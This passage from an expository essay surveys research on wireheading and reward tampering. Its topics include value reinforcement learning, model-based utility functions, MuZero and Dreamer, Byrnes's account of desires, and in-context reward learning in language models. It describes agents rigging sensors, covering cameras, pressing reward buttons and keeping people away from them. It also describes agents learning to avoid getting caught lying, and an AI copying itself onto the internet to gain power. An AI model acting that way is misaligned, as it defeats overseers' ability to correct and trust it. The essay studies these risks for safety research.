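A chess-playing agent might think it two-thirds likely that its user dislikes losses and one-third likely that its user likes them. A loss is worth −1 in the first case and +1 in the second, and an undecided game is worth 0 in both. Losing without tampering has an expected value of −1/3, so the agent should avoid it. But suppose the agent can also lose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. A reward of 1 after a loss is consistent only with a user who likes losses. The agent foresees that it will be certain afterwards that its user likes them, so it values the plan at 1 and carries it out. Everitt and Hutter proved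 that, without further restrictions, the value V(a) that such an agent assigns to an action always equals the expected reward, so the agent tampers exactly when an ordinary reward-maximiser would.

Their remedy restricts the agent to actions for which

B(r|s) = C(r|s)

in every situation the action might lead to. The left side is the probability of a reward given everything the agent knows about the world, including the state of its sensors. The right side is the probability it would expect from its opinion of the user's wishes alone. With the rigged sensor, the probability of a reward of 1 is 1 on the left and 1/3 on the right, which rules the action out. After an honest loss both are 1/3. Among the permitted actions, the value simplifies to

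V(a) = Σ_{s,u} B(s|a)·C(u)·u(s)

and the reward no longer appears in it. The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives. What it can't do is choose an action because of the direction in which that action will push its opinion. Everitt and Hutter compare this to a fridge: deciding to look inside should tell you nothing about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should.

This approach is called *value reinforcement learning*. Its advantage over most safeguards is that designers don't have to list the actions that count as tampering. In a toy model with 20 situations and ten candidate utility functions, a reward-maximiser always chose a situation with a falsified reward of 3, the maximum. The restricted agent could choose only from the permitted actions, and under most settings none of these led to a falsified reward. But the theory covers only a single action followed by a single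 reward, and it requires the two sets of beliefs to agree wherever the sensors are accurate. In the toy model, two situations known to have accurate sensors were enough to work out a suitable C. Nobody has shown how to do this for an agent whose users' wishes can't be captured by a list of ten utility functions.

### Tampering with what the function sees

Current-function planning protects the reward function but not its inputs. If the robot's reward function counts trash in a camera image, a picture of a clean floor taped over the lens earns the highest reward, so a robot that plans with its current function still has an incentive to cover the lens with one.

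In a second version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds the agent sees in the goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four places in its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

In principle, a reward function that takes the agent's whole history as input can prevent this. It could give reward only if the agent moved one step up and one step right and then stopped, which is the best way to gather the real diamond on this map. Such a function exists for any task that a fixed sequence of choices can reliably accomplish. However, designers who know the right sequence might as well program the agent to follow it.

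Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes a more practical solution, in which the agent first infers a model of the world from its actions and observations and then computes utility from the state of the model. Most people do this without noticing. In Hibbard's example, his dogs are out of sight, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about the dogs in his mental model, not about what he can see. Watching a film changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs. This approach blocks the delusion box, because a robot that used it would remember taping over its lens and would still believe that there was trash on the floor.

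The designers have to define the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests writing it in terms of specifications, such as descriptions or images of a person, that the agent later matches to structures in the model. The designers must then know roughly what the world contains, and the match may fail. Hibbard demonstrates the idea with two examples but doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents.

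Everitt and colleagues add that another form of time-inconsistency can arise here. One model might represent 90% confidence that the floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses these numbers would then reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the room had changed. This may give the agent an incentive to keep its present model, but only if it takes the change into account when planning. Even without this incentive, the reward function must interpret the beliefs correctly, and the observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is done.

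The agent's beliefs also have to be accurate. Hibbard (2013) replies in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. That is true of gross errors, but a model can be good enough for everyday work and still be wrong about the few situations in which tampering is advantageous.

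### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents, divides the subject by how hard it is to build the right scoring system into the planner. *Stable Pointers to Value II* calls the standard planner's incentive to manipulate its scoring system the *easy problem* of wireheading. Current-function planning removes this incentive. Demski calls planners that assess plans with the scoring system itself *observation-utility agents*, a term from Dewey.

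The *hard problem* arises when the judge is a person. The designers then have to define a measure of how much the person likes a plan, and the agent can usually manipulate that measure. Learning the measure from examples doesn't solve this. An agent that learns what "building a bridge" means from labelled camera images can satisfy its classifier by playing a video of a bridge to the camera. The trainers can add that trick as a negative example, but they would have to think of every other trick too.

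If the classifier works on the agent's model of the physical world, as Hibbard's proposal suggests, it should reject new tricks for the right reason, which is that no bridge is standing in the model. But because people labelled the examples, the hypothesis that "building a bridge" means "what people labelled as building a bridge" always fits the examples at least as well as the intended meaning does. A negative example can't separate the two, since to do so the trainers would have to label the same case both positive and negative. This is close to Cohen's argument about the box and the camera, but here it applies to an agent that receives no reward while it acts.

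Demski suggests asking people to judge the hypotheses directly, for instance using made-up cases set in worlds where nobody is labelling bridges. People would have to understand the agent's model to do this, which is a large problem of its own.

*Approval-directed* agents, like the short-sighted approval learners in REALab, maximise a person's approval one action at a time. Demski doubts whether the learned model of that approval can be trusted and whether such agents can compete with ones that plan ahead. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", tests a related method in a gridworld where an agent can cheat by blocking a camera. Its PPO agent started with a policy that always cheated. Training with MONA removed the cheating and taught the intended behaviour in about as many steps as learning from scratch. The method therefore changed what training reinforced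 and didn't merely keep the agent from discovering the cheat.

### From gridworlds to trained agents

Planning by the current reward function does not make a badly specified function safe. A current-function planner in the boat race would still circle the green blocks, because its current function awards points for them. Everitt and colleagues limit their claims to tampering, and they leave open whether a learned model inside the agent would pursue the objective its designers gave it. One can check which function scores the plans when the planner is written out as a program, but this remains an empirical question for a neural network trained to imitate such a planner.

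Researchers have seldom built these agents. In their post, Everitt and colleagues report a small experiment on an earlier version of rocks and diamonds that starts out rewarding diamonds. Their agent learned one value function for the number of diamonds in the goal area and another for the number of rocks, and the current reward function determined which one it maximised. A standard learner soon found how to tamper with the reward function and collected more reward, while this agent left the function alone and did much better at gathering diamonds. Because the agent was not a planner, the result shows that a critic can have the same protection as a planner if it predicts features of the world instead of reward. However, the designers need to know which features matter, and Everitt and colleagues expect model-free algorithms to be harder to convert in general.

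Opryshko and colleagues' check on surprising experiences applies the same principle to larger value-based learners, since the agent's current values decide what it may learn from. They prove that if the agent's estimate of a policy's true return is never off by more than ε, accepting an experience can lower its true return by at most 2ε compared with rejecting it. Training on the simulated bodies takes 1.8 to 4.2 times as long with the check.

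Comparing the agent just before and after a single training step didn't reliably stop the exploits. One step hardly changes the policy, and by the time the behaviour does change, the critic and the reward predictor have both learned to rate the exploit highly. The program therefore has to simulate many training steps ahead, while the current values still rate the resulting behaviour poorly.

The initial training without the exploit can be short. In the simplest gridworld, 300 steps were enough for every run to avoid the exploit later, but with no such training the protected agent did no better than an unprotected one. Opryshko and colleagues also tried removing the check and freezing the reward predictor after the initial training. The resulting agent matched one trained on the true reward in five of seven tasks. In the other two, the learner exploited errors in the frozen predictor. In one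 run with a simulated four-legged body, the predicted return rose far above anything the body could achieve, while its actual performance collapsed.

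## Planners that must learn what is rewarding, in machines and in brains

Current-function planning requires an agent to query its reward function, which most real planners cannot do. A program that plays an Atari game, for example, observes its score but has no access to the rule that produces it. Such agents learn a reward predictor from the rewards they have received and use it to evaluate possible futures. Whether they seek reward then depends on what the predictor has learned to respond to.

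### Planning before each move and planning during training

MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2019, plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, although nobody told it the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions:

s⁰ = h(observations so far)

(r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k−1}, a^k)

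(p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)

Here h turns what the program has seen into an internal state. Given an imagined action, g predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state. From any internal state, f predicts which moves look promising (p) and how much reward will follow in the long run (v). By applying g repeatedly, MuZero can follow an imagined line of play, which it scores as

r¹ + γ·r² + … + γ^{n−1}·rⁿ + γⁿ·vⁿ

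MuZero searches through possible lines of play before every move, with 800 simulations in a board game and 50 in an Atari game, and favours the moves that the search explored most. Training pushes the predicted rewards towards the observed ones. The internal state is trained only to help predict rewards, values and moves, so it doesn't have to match the real state of the game or hold enough detail to redraw the screen. Training therefore does little to make MuZero model a button that has never affected rewards, values or moves, even if the button is in plain view.

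Dreamer also learns a world model and a reward predictor, but it uses them to look ahead only during training. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version. The world model starts from remembered situations and generates imagined sequences of up to 16 steps. The reward predictor gives each step a reward, a critic estimates the rewards that would follow, and a REINFORCE update adjusts the policy. In the real environment, the agent samples actions from this policy. Dreamer did well on more than 150 tasks with the same settings, and it was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data.

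Textbooks call both MuZero and Dreamer model-based, but the two systems use predicted reward differently when making decisions. MuZero compares its moves by predicted reward every time it acts. Dreamer's policy no longer needs the predictor after training, just as an actor can run without its critic. If engineers corrected a predictor that overrated something, MuZero's next move could change, but Dreamer would behave as before until it had trained further. Seeking *predicted* reward is thus built into MuZero's design, whereas in Dreamer, as in any policy-gradient learner, training may favour it.

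The difference is partly one of degree. When Schrittwieser and colleagues cut MuZero's search to a single simulation, so that the policy network alone chose each move, it still played Atari games well. Longer searches helped slightly, up to about 100 simulations. Search helped much more in Go. A policy can evidently learn much of what a search finds, which could presumably include a preference for reward buttons.

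### World-model agents since 2025

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded play and then trains its policy purely in imagination. Getting diamonds in Minecraft takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it without interacting with the game during training. Because it never tests its policy in the real game during training, it can't find out when its reward predictor has overrated an imagined situation. However, the training penalises the policy for straying from a frozen copy of an earlier policy that imitated the recordings, which should limit how far it can exploit such errors.

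DWELL applies the same idea to a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which one model with 3 billion weights serves as both world model and policy. The model trains with PPO on imagined experience and regularly returns to the real environment to correct its predictions. Across five visual environments, it succeeded 38% of the time on average, compared with 28% for GRPO and 18% for PPO with the same amount of real interaction, though GRPO was far better at navigation.

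Other systems plan at the moment of decision. *MA-WAM* (2026) describes a planner for teams of agents that predicts the results of several candidate actions and ranks them by total predicted reward. The robot arms in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) and *RoboJEPA* (2026) plan without reward. They receive a picture of the goal and choose the actions whose predicted result looks most like it. Such an arm would have no reason to press a reward button, but it might put a photograph of the finished job in front of its camera, as the goal-seeking agent with a delusion box would.

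Agima, the system in *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026), is harder to classify. It generates an image of what an action would lead to and reasons about the image before acting. WebDreamer, which the survey *World Models* (2026) covers, does something similar in words, using a language model to describe what each click on a web page would do. Agima looks ahead as MuZero does, but it has no formula for ranking the futures it imagines. Reward affects how it compares those futures only through its weights, which are trained by reinforcement learning on task success.

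| Agent | When it imagines outcomes | What judges them | Role of predicted reward when it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Before each move | Learned reward and value predictors | Ranks the moves |
| MA-WAM | Before each action | Learned reward predictor | Ranks the actions |
| Dreamer, DWELL | During training | Learned reward and value predictors | None |
| V-JEPA 2, RoboJEPA | Before each action | Likeness to a goal image | None |
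| Agima | Before each action | The agent's own learned reasoning | None explicitly |

### Two predictors for the robot

Suppose the robot has binned trash for months and has never pressed the button. A display on the wall shows the counter, which has gone up by 1 for each piece of trash. The robot's reward predictor might have learned "1 for each piece of trash in the bin" or "1 for each point the counter rises". Both rules fit all the robot's past rewards, and they match Cohen's distal and proximal hypotheses, respectively. Suppose the robot also understands the wiring well enough to predict that pressing the button would add 10 to the counter.

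If the reward predictor responds to trash, it predicts a reward of 0 for pressing the button, and a robot that plans with it bins trash. If it responds to the counter instead, it predicts 10, and the robot presses the button as soon as its search includes that action. Both robots predict the same effect on the counter, and differ only in which part of the picture their predictors attach reward to.

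With the counter predictor, a Dreamer-style robot could also learn to press a button it had never touched. Its policy would first have to try the press in imagination, which it initially does one time in a million. But imagined attempts take little time, so the robot will probably learn the press sooner than a policy-gradient learner in a real room.

Hafner and colleagues set the output weights of Dreamer's reward predictor to zero at the start of training, because random weights could produce large reward predictions and delay learning. An unfamiliar object therefore starts with no predicted reward.

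### Desires and the process that edits them

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, builds a general account on this point in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He divides a model-based learner into an agent that plans by its present desires and a separate process that edits those desires to match the reward. If the agent values an outcome at 10 and the outcome brings a reward of −5, the editing process lowers the value of whatever seems responsible. This process has no understanding of the world, so it uses rules of thumb, such as adjusting whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. The whole system tends towards higher reward, but the agent pursues what it has come to desire.

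The agent can desire only things it can represent, which include its reward signal once it understands that it has one. Byrnes distinguishes a *weak wireheading drive*, which is wanting more reward, all else being equal, from a *strong* one, which is wanting reward and nothing else. He expects the weak kind to be much more likely, because the editing process also gives credit to food, friends and everything else that accompanies reward. The drive's strength depends on when credit arrives, what has already received it, and which kinds of explanation the learner prefers.

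Timing matters because credit may go mainly to what the agent noticed just before the reward. The reward signal itself comes slightly too late to get much credit, but a visible button press comes at exactly the right time, so the agent could still learn to want the press. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes argues that a few rewarded presses would make a brain-like AI want the button pressed, as a few doses make people want a drug, but that just hearing about the button would not.

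Byrnes calls the next factor "finders keepers". When an agent can already predict its rewards, the prediction errors vanish and the editing process makes no further changes. If a child learns that candy is rewarding and later learns that certain brain signals accompany the candy, that knowledge alone doesn't make the child want the brain signals. Psychologists call the same effect in animals *blocking*.

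A predictor with two weights shows how much the order of learning can matter:

predicted reward = w₁·(trash binned) + w₂·(rise in counter)

These weights are updated in the same way as those for "red" and "round", except that each change is also multiplied by the size of the feature. If the robot learned its job before the display was put up, w₁ is 1 and the predictions are already right, so w₂ stays at 0 when the display appears. The robot then predicts no reward from pressing the button. If the display was there from the beginning, the two features always rose together, so both weights end up at 0.5. The robot then predicts a reward of 1 from binning trash and 5 from pressing the button.

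Even when the credit is shared, any w₂ above 0.1 makes pressing the button look better than binning, because the press moves the counter ten times as far. Byrnes hopes that an agent with a weak drive would weigh it against other concerns and act cautiously. But with a predictor this simple, even a weak drive leads the agent to tamper if tampering raises the predicted reward enough.

The cue learned first keeps all the credit only if the learning rule also leaves old weights unchanged. Schrittwieser and colleagues add a small penalty on large weights to MuZero's training, a common practice. In the two-weight predictor, this penalty favours weights of 0.5 and 0.5 over 1 and 0, because their squares add up to 0.5 instead of 1. With continued training, the counter would slowly gain half the credit, even though the robot had learned about trash first.

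An accidental press also removes the protection. The robot receives a reward of 10 when it expected 0, and with a step size of 0.002, this error raises w₂ from 0 to 0.2. The robot then expects 2 from another press and 1.2 from binning trash, so it can plan for more presses, for instance by keeping people away from the button.

The last factor is the learner's *priors*. Byrnes suggests that some learners may tend to credit simple functions of what they sense over abstract ideas about the world. The robot might then credit the number on the display over the idea of a clean floor. Byrnes says he is still unsure how this works in the brain.

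A planner of this kind may also resist the editing process. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes points out that many people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, much as Turner's clever robot leaves the button alone. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and so change their own reward to fit their values. This resembles the current-function planner that walks around its user to avoid a correction, except that nobody wrote the function this agent is protecting.

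### Rats, patients and the experience machine

The rats that James Olds and Peter Milner studied in 1954 are the usual evidence that brains seek reward for its own sake. In a 1965 experiment by Routtenberg and Lindy, rats had an hour a day to press levers for food or brain stimulation, and some chose stimulation until they starved. All these animals had felt the stimulation before they pursued it, and a Q-learner, which can't plan, would do the same. The experiments show how strong a desire can become after a few rewards, but not that a brain would look for such a lever before feeling the stimulation.

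In 2013 Robinson and Berridge found that rats can want something they have only ever found unpleasant. The rats learned to avoid a lever whose appearance signalled a squirt of unpleasantly salty water. The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats of salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, though they had not yet tasted salt while depleted. A stored estimate of the lever's reward would still have been negative. Byrnes proposes that the brain learns to predict features of an outcome, such as saltiness, and an innate circuit weighs those features by the body's current needs. The small diamond-gathering agent that Everitt and colleagues trained similarly made separate estimates for diamonds and rocks.

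People with electrodes in their brains have behaved somewhat like the 1954 rats. In the early 1970s a patient of the psychiatrist Robert Heath pressed his stimulation button more than a thousand times in three hours and protested when the staff disconnected him. Portenoy and colleagues reported in 1986 on a woman with an electrode for chronic pain who stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She tampered with the device to raise the current. At times she begged others to limit her access to it, then demanded it back.

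That looks like a powerful wireheading drive competing with other desires, as Byrnes's account predicts. It is less clear that the electrodes delivered reward in the reinforcement-learning sense, since Byrnes thinks feelings of pleasure have a complicated relationship with the brain's reward signal. Two patients are also too few to show how common such a response is.

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people would plug into an *experience machine* that gave them any experiences they liked. Most say they would refuse. But when Felipe De Brigard asked people in 2010 to imagine they were already in such a machine, without describing their real lives, only about half wanted to leave. So people seem to refuse partly because they are attached to the lives they have. This fits the idea that people desire the particular things they have learned to value, though what they say about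 an imaginary machine is weak evidence of what they would do with a real one.

de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, offers another explanation for the refusal. On this view, reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity that the mind tries to maximise, just as signals from the retina are evidence about how far away something is. Manufactured reward would then be like an optical illusion, which a person can discount after learning where it comes from. Ordinary temporal-difference learning would still find the right values, provided the signals are correct on average. They might not be, for instance if what matters is a healthy diet but the signal responds to sugar.

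The view explains why people look down on wireheading, but it doesn't explain as easily why the two patients pressed even though they knew a wire was producing the sensation. Knowing the source of a signal doesn't stop the brain from learning from it. A designer could build an agent that discounts signals it knows to be false, but an agent wouldn't do this by default.

### Do more capable planners seek reward more closely?

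Seth Herd, who studied dopamine and decision-making as a neuroscientist, thinks that people do optimise for reward but are bad at it. Someone considering the experience machine imagines a few vivid outcomes and roughly averages how rewarding they seem. The thought of leaving one's family in distress is so vivid that it outweighs years of pleasant experiences. A better reasoner would add up future reward more accurately, so Herd expects more capable people, and more capable model-based AI, to pursue reward more closely. He accepts Turner's argument for policy gradients but doesn't think it covers the systems worth worrying about.

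One objection is that many clever and rational people sacrifice their comfort, and sometimes their lives, for things they care about. Even if cleverer people were slightly more interested in reward, that would hardly show that reward is their goal.

Much of the disagreement depends on what an agent's predictor is supposed to predict. Better planning makes the robot better at getting whatever its predictor rates highly, so if that is binning trash, a robot that plans better will bin more trash. Herd's conclusion follows if greater capability also makes the predictor accurate about things the robot has never tried, because the accurate prediction for a press is 10.

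Whether that happens depends on how the parts connect. In MuZero, a network trained on past rewards predicts reward, so a fact the system has learned elsewhere needn't change the prediction. Byrnes has this kind of separation in mind when he writes that learning how candy affects the brain doesn't make one crave brain signals. A designer could instead have the agent reason explicitly about how much reward each plan would bring. Herd would be right about such an agent, which could read the wiring diagram and give the button a 10 that same day.

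Herd adds that wireheading may not decide humanity's fate. An agent that wanted lasting reward would need a long-term plan to secure it, and its other motives, perhaps including some concern for people, would influence that plan.

### Reward functions that see only behaviour

A planner may learn to evade whatever computes its reward signal, even if it has no interest in the signal itself. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, a July 2025 essay, Byrnes calls a reward function *behaviorist* if it depends only on the agent's outward behaviour and the state of the world. Game scores and graders trained on human judgements both qualify. Such a function can't punish lying as such, because it can respond only to the lies it detects.

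Suppose a supervisor catches nine lies in ten and deducts 10 points for each one he catches and nothing for the rest. A predictor that responds to lying learns to predict the average, −9, so it is off by 1 when the supervisor catches the lie and by 9 when he doesn't. A predictor that responds to whether the supervisor will catch the lie is always right. Training therefore shifts the predicted penalty from lying to getting caught, and a planner that uses these predictions will look for lies that the supervisor won't catch. An aversion to lying could survive if the supervisor caught every lie, but Byrnes thinks that is impossible.

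Byrnes expects the outcome to be an AI that behaves well in the laboratory but would, if it could get away with it, send a copy of itself onto the internet to gather money and power. A copy with those resources would help the AI with almost any goal, whether it wants high scores or good scientific papers. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the AI seeking reward, although Byrnes expects such an AI to care about impressing its graders.

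Developers could set traps that look like chances to escape, and punish the AI when it takes one. Byrnes replies that a prisoner who has been caught and punished several times learns to recognise a bad opportunity, but still wants to get out and will leave when the guards are gone. Another objection is that a learner should prefer "follow the rules" because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". But MuZero can learn to avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue, and Byrnes sees no reason why a stronger system couldn't learn an exception about getting caught.

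That reply works where the training data contain the exception. An AI that has got away with small lies has evidence only about small lies. Whether it would also want to take over a laboratory depends on how its desires extend to new situations, which Byrnes says in *Reward button alignment* is always hard to predict. He concedes that AI assistants monitoring the training might stop an AI from sliding all the way from flattery to serious deception. He applies the argument mainly to brain-like planners, and to language models only if reinforcement learning comes to supply most of their abilities.

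Byrnes thinks human kindness comes from a different type of innate reward, which depends partly on what a person is thinking. Nobody yet knows how to write such a reward function for a machine.

The question became more pressing in April 2025, when David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that future AI will learn mostly from interacting with the world. They propose basing rewards on measurable quantities. For example, if a user asks to get fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, and the network would adjust over time according to how satisfied the user is.

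In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes agrees that such agents are coming but thinks the proposed rewards would make them dangerous. A planner could raise the step count by strapping the user's tracker to a paint shaker or forcing the user to exercise. Adjusting the mixture of reward signals doesn't help if every mixture has an exploit like this.

Silver said in a podcast interview that he doesn't claim to have the answers, but that a system that responds to people's distress would change course when it began to cause harm. That is reasonable to expect of an agent that makes an ordinary mistake and leaves the feedback alone. But if the agent plans to control the feedback itself, any correction would have to come through feedback that the agent already controls.

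## How a model-free network can learn to plan and to track reward

Turner limits the argument against reward-seeking to model-free policy-gradient methods, which leaves out planners such as AIXI and MuZero. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about machine learning, argues that even this limited claim is too broad. A policy-gradient update contains no model of the world and doesn't give the policy its reward as an input. But the network it trains might learn to model the world and pursue reward, because the training algorithm doesn't determine which algorithm the network learns to run. Gwern compares this to evolution, which can't plan, yet produced people who think several moves ahead when they want to win at Go.

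The objection claims that model-free training can produce a planner and that such a planner can aim at reward. The evidence for planning is good, but it comes mostly from networks that don't receive their reward as an input. Evidence of planning is much weaker in the networks that do.

### A bandit whose payoffs swap

Gwern's example is a *two-armed bandit*, a choice between two levers that give rewards at different rates. Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 75%, the right lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 25%, and both give 0 otherwise.

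One network has no inputs and no memory, so it can learn only how often to pull each arm. REINFORCE trains it to pull left. Then training stops and the payoffs swap. The network keeps pulling left indefinitely, since no information about the swap can reach it. If training resumes, the network adapts slowly because it rarely tries the right arm. If it was pulling left 99.9% of the time and follows the average update with a step size of 0.1, it takes about 10,000 pulls to favour the right arm.

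The other network is *recurrent*, which means that it carries an internal state h from one step to the next. It also receives its last action and last reward as inputs:

h_t = f_θ(h_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1})

a_t ~ π_θ(· | h_t)

REINFORCE trains this network over many episodes in which the arms sometimes swap. After a swap, staying with the old arm earns an average of 0.25 per pull and switching earns 0.75, so training reinforces switching. The engineers then freeze the weights θ. When the arms next swap, the network fails a few times, and these failures change h, so it moves to the other arm even though θ is fixed.

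Bayes' rule gives the number of failures that should be enough. A failure is three times as likely from the worse arm as from the better one (3/4 against 1/4), so each failure triples the odds that the arms have swapped. If c is the chance that they swapped just before the run of failures began, then after n failures in a row

odds of a swap = c/(1 − c) · 3ⁿ

| Failures in a row | Probability of a swap if c = 10% | If c = 1% | If c = 0.1% |
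|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 75% | 21% | 3% |
| 4 | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| 5 | 96% | 71% | 20% |
| 6 | 99% | 88% | 42% |
| 7 | 99.6% | 96% | 69% |

The network should switch arms once a swap is more likely than not. This takes three failures if the chance of a swap before the first failure is 10%, five if it is 1%, and seven if it is 0.1%. Testing the other arm sooner has no benefit, because here a pull of either arm is equally informative about which is better. If there is a 1% chance of a swap before every pull, and not only before the first failure, four failures are enough. If the better arm always gave a reward, a single failure would prove that a swap had happened.

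Gwern argues that the recurrent network has learned the equivalent of this calculation, and that REINFORCE has therefore produced an algorithm that does optimise reward. Neuroscientists use much the same test on animals and call it reversal learning. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) analyses a version in which mice choose between two water spouts, only one of which gives water at a time.

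### Learning to learn from reward

In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) built networks of this kind and called the method *deep meta-reinforcement learning*. An ordinary algorithm, here A2C, slowly trains the weights over many related tasks. The network then learns quickly within each task by updating its internal state. *RL²* (2016) introduced the same idea at about the same time.

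Wang and colleagues tested their networks with frozen weights. On simple two-armed bandits, the network did better than two standard hand-designed algorithms but worse than the optimal one. In another test, the payoffs changed during each episode, quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. The network had to infer the rate from its rewards, and it changed its choices faster when the payoffs were less stable, as an ideal Bayesian learner would. When the researchers removed the reward input, performance on the simple bandits fell to chance, which shows that the network was using the rewards it observed.

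It is less clear whether the network was also planning. Wang and colleagues used a test from neuroscience in which action A usually leads to one room and action B to another, and one of the rooms gives a reward much more often. Suppose the agent chooses B, happens to land in the room that A usually leads to, and gets a reward there. A simple habit learner would repeat B, but an agent that uses its knowledge of where each action usually leads would switch to A, as the network did. Wang and colleagues still suspect that the network wasn't looking ahead, because a model-free system with a suitable representation of the situation can behave the same way.

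Training doesn't always produce a good inner learner. In a task based on an experiment with monkeys, the network saw two unfamiliar images and had to find out which one earned reward. A successful network chose correctly from the second trial on. With the best architecture and settings, 43% of training runs produced a successful network.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The clearest evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on Sokoban with an actor-critic method. The network has no built-in world model or search procedure, but it repeats its internal computation several times before each move. It solved 99% of new levels at the standard difficulty.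 Forcing the trained network to stand still for a few steps at the start of a level let it solve about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. The extra time would be of little use to a network that had only memorized a large set of automatic responses.

That evidence is behavioural. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the internal activity of a network of the same type. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activity. For every square, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. They did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the network sometimes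 replaced a blocked route with another.

A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also changed the network's activity. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the network would normally take the short one. Then they added the pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Depending on which layer they changed, the network solved 90% to 99% of the levels using the long route when the route was for the player, and 56% to 81% when it was for a box. Random patterns of similar size succeeded in 28% to 34% of cases for the player and 4% to 32% for the box. The network's moves therefore depend on the plan that the probes detect.

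*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the mechanism in the weights of a similar network. Some parts of the network's internal state store the direction in which a box will move from each square. Together these directions form paths, which the weights extend step by step. When a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along the path and erases it.

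Taufeeque and colleagues then compared the network's internal scoring of paths with the reward it was trained on. The reward function gave a small penalty for every step, but the scores did not reflect a path's length. The network usually took the shorter of two routes only because the shorter one connected to its target first. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer route.

Model-free training can thus produce a planner, so Gwern is right about that half of the objection. But this planner works with boxes and targets, and its policy receives no reward as input. The network also contains a critic that predicts reward, but Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic probably gets its estimate by counting the squares on the planned paths. If so, the network forms the plan first and derives the reward estimate from it, whereas MuZero uses predicted reward to choose among plans.

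### Scores in a language model's context

A language model can receive its past rewards as text. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) asked models to attempt the same task repeatedly, with their weights fixed. Each prompt included the earlier attempts, with a number labelled "Reward" after each attempt or step. One task was to combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. After 50 attempts, GPT-4.1 had solved 90% of the puzzles, compared with 49% when it made independent attempts and a checker picked the best.

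Song and colleagues call this in-context reinforcement learning. As evidence, they report that performance dropped when they set all the scores to zero. They also measured attention in another model, Qwen3-32B, as it read earlier attempts. In 29% of the attention heads they examined, attention to an attempt was correlated with its score, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The correlation shows that the scores affected how the model read the attempts, but not that those heads caused the improvement.

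*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (2026) disputes this explanation. Kwon, Koh and colleagues gave Qwen-3.5-9B its earlier attempts with true scores, reversed scores, random scores or no scores, and the model improved by nearly the same amount each time. They then gave six models identical sets of attempts and varied only the scores. Showing the attempts with true scores helped in 147 combinations of model and programming problem, but true scores worked better than both reversed and random scores in only 14 of these.

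Showing the model the attempts affected its answers more than showing it the scores. Qwen-3.5-9B tended to copy what was in its context, including failures. Without any history, 16% of its answers matched one of the stored attempts. With the attempts and their true scores in its context, 31% did, and labelling every attempt a failure lowered this only to about 27%. The scores did push the model towards good attempts and away from bad ones, but by Kwon and colleagues' measure this effect was at most about 14% as large as the effect of showing an attempt.

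The two groups used different models and prompts, which may explain part of the disagreement. Kwon and colleagues did not test any very large models or any trained specifically to learn from rewards in context. For the models they did test, improvement over repeated attempts is poor evidence that a model is following its score.

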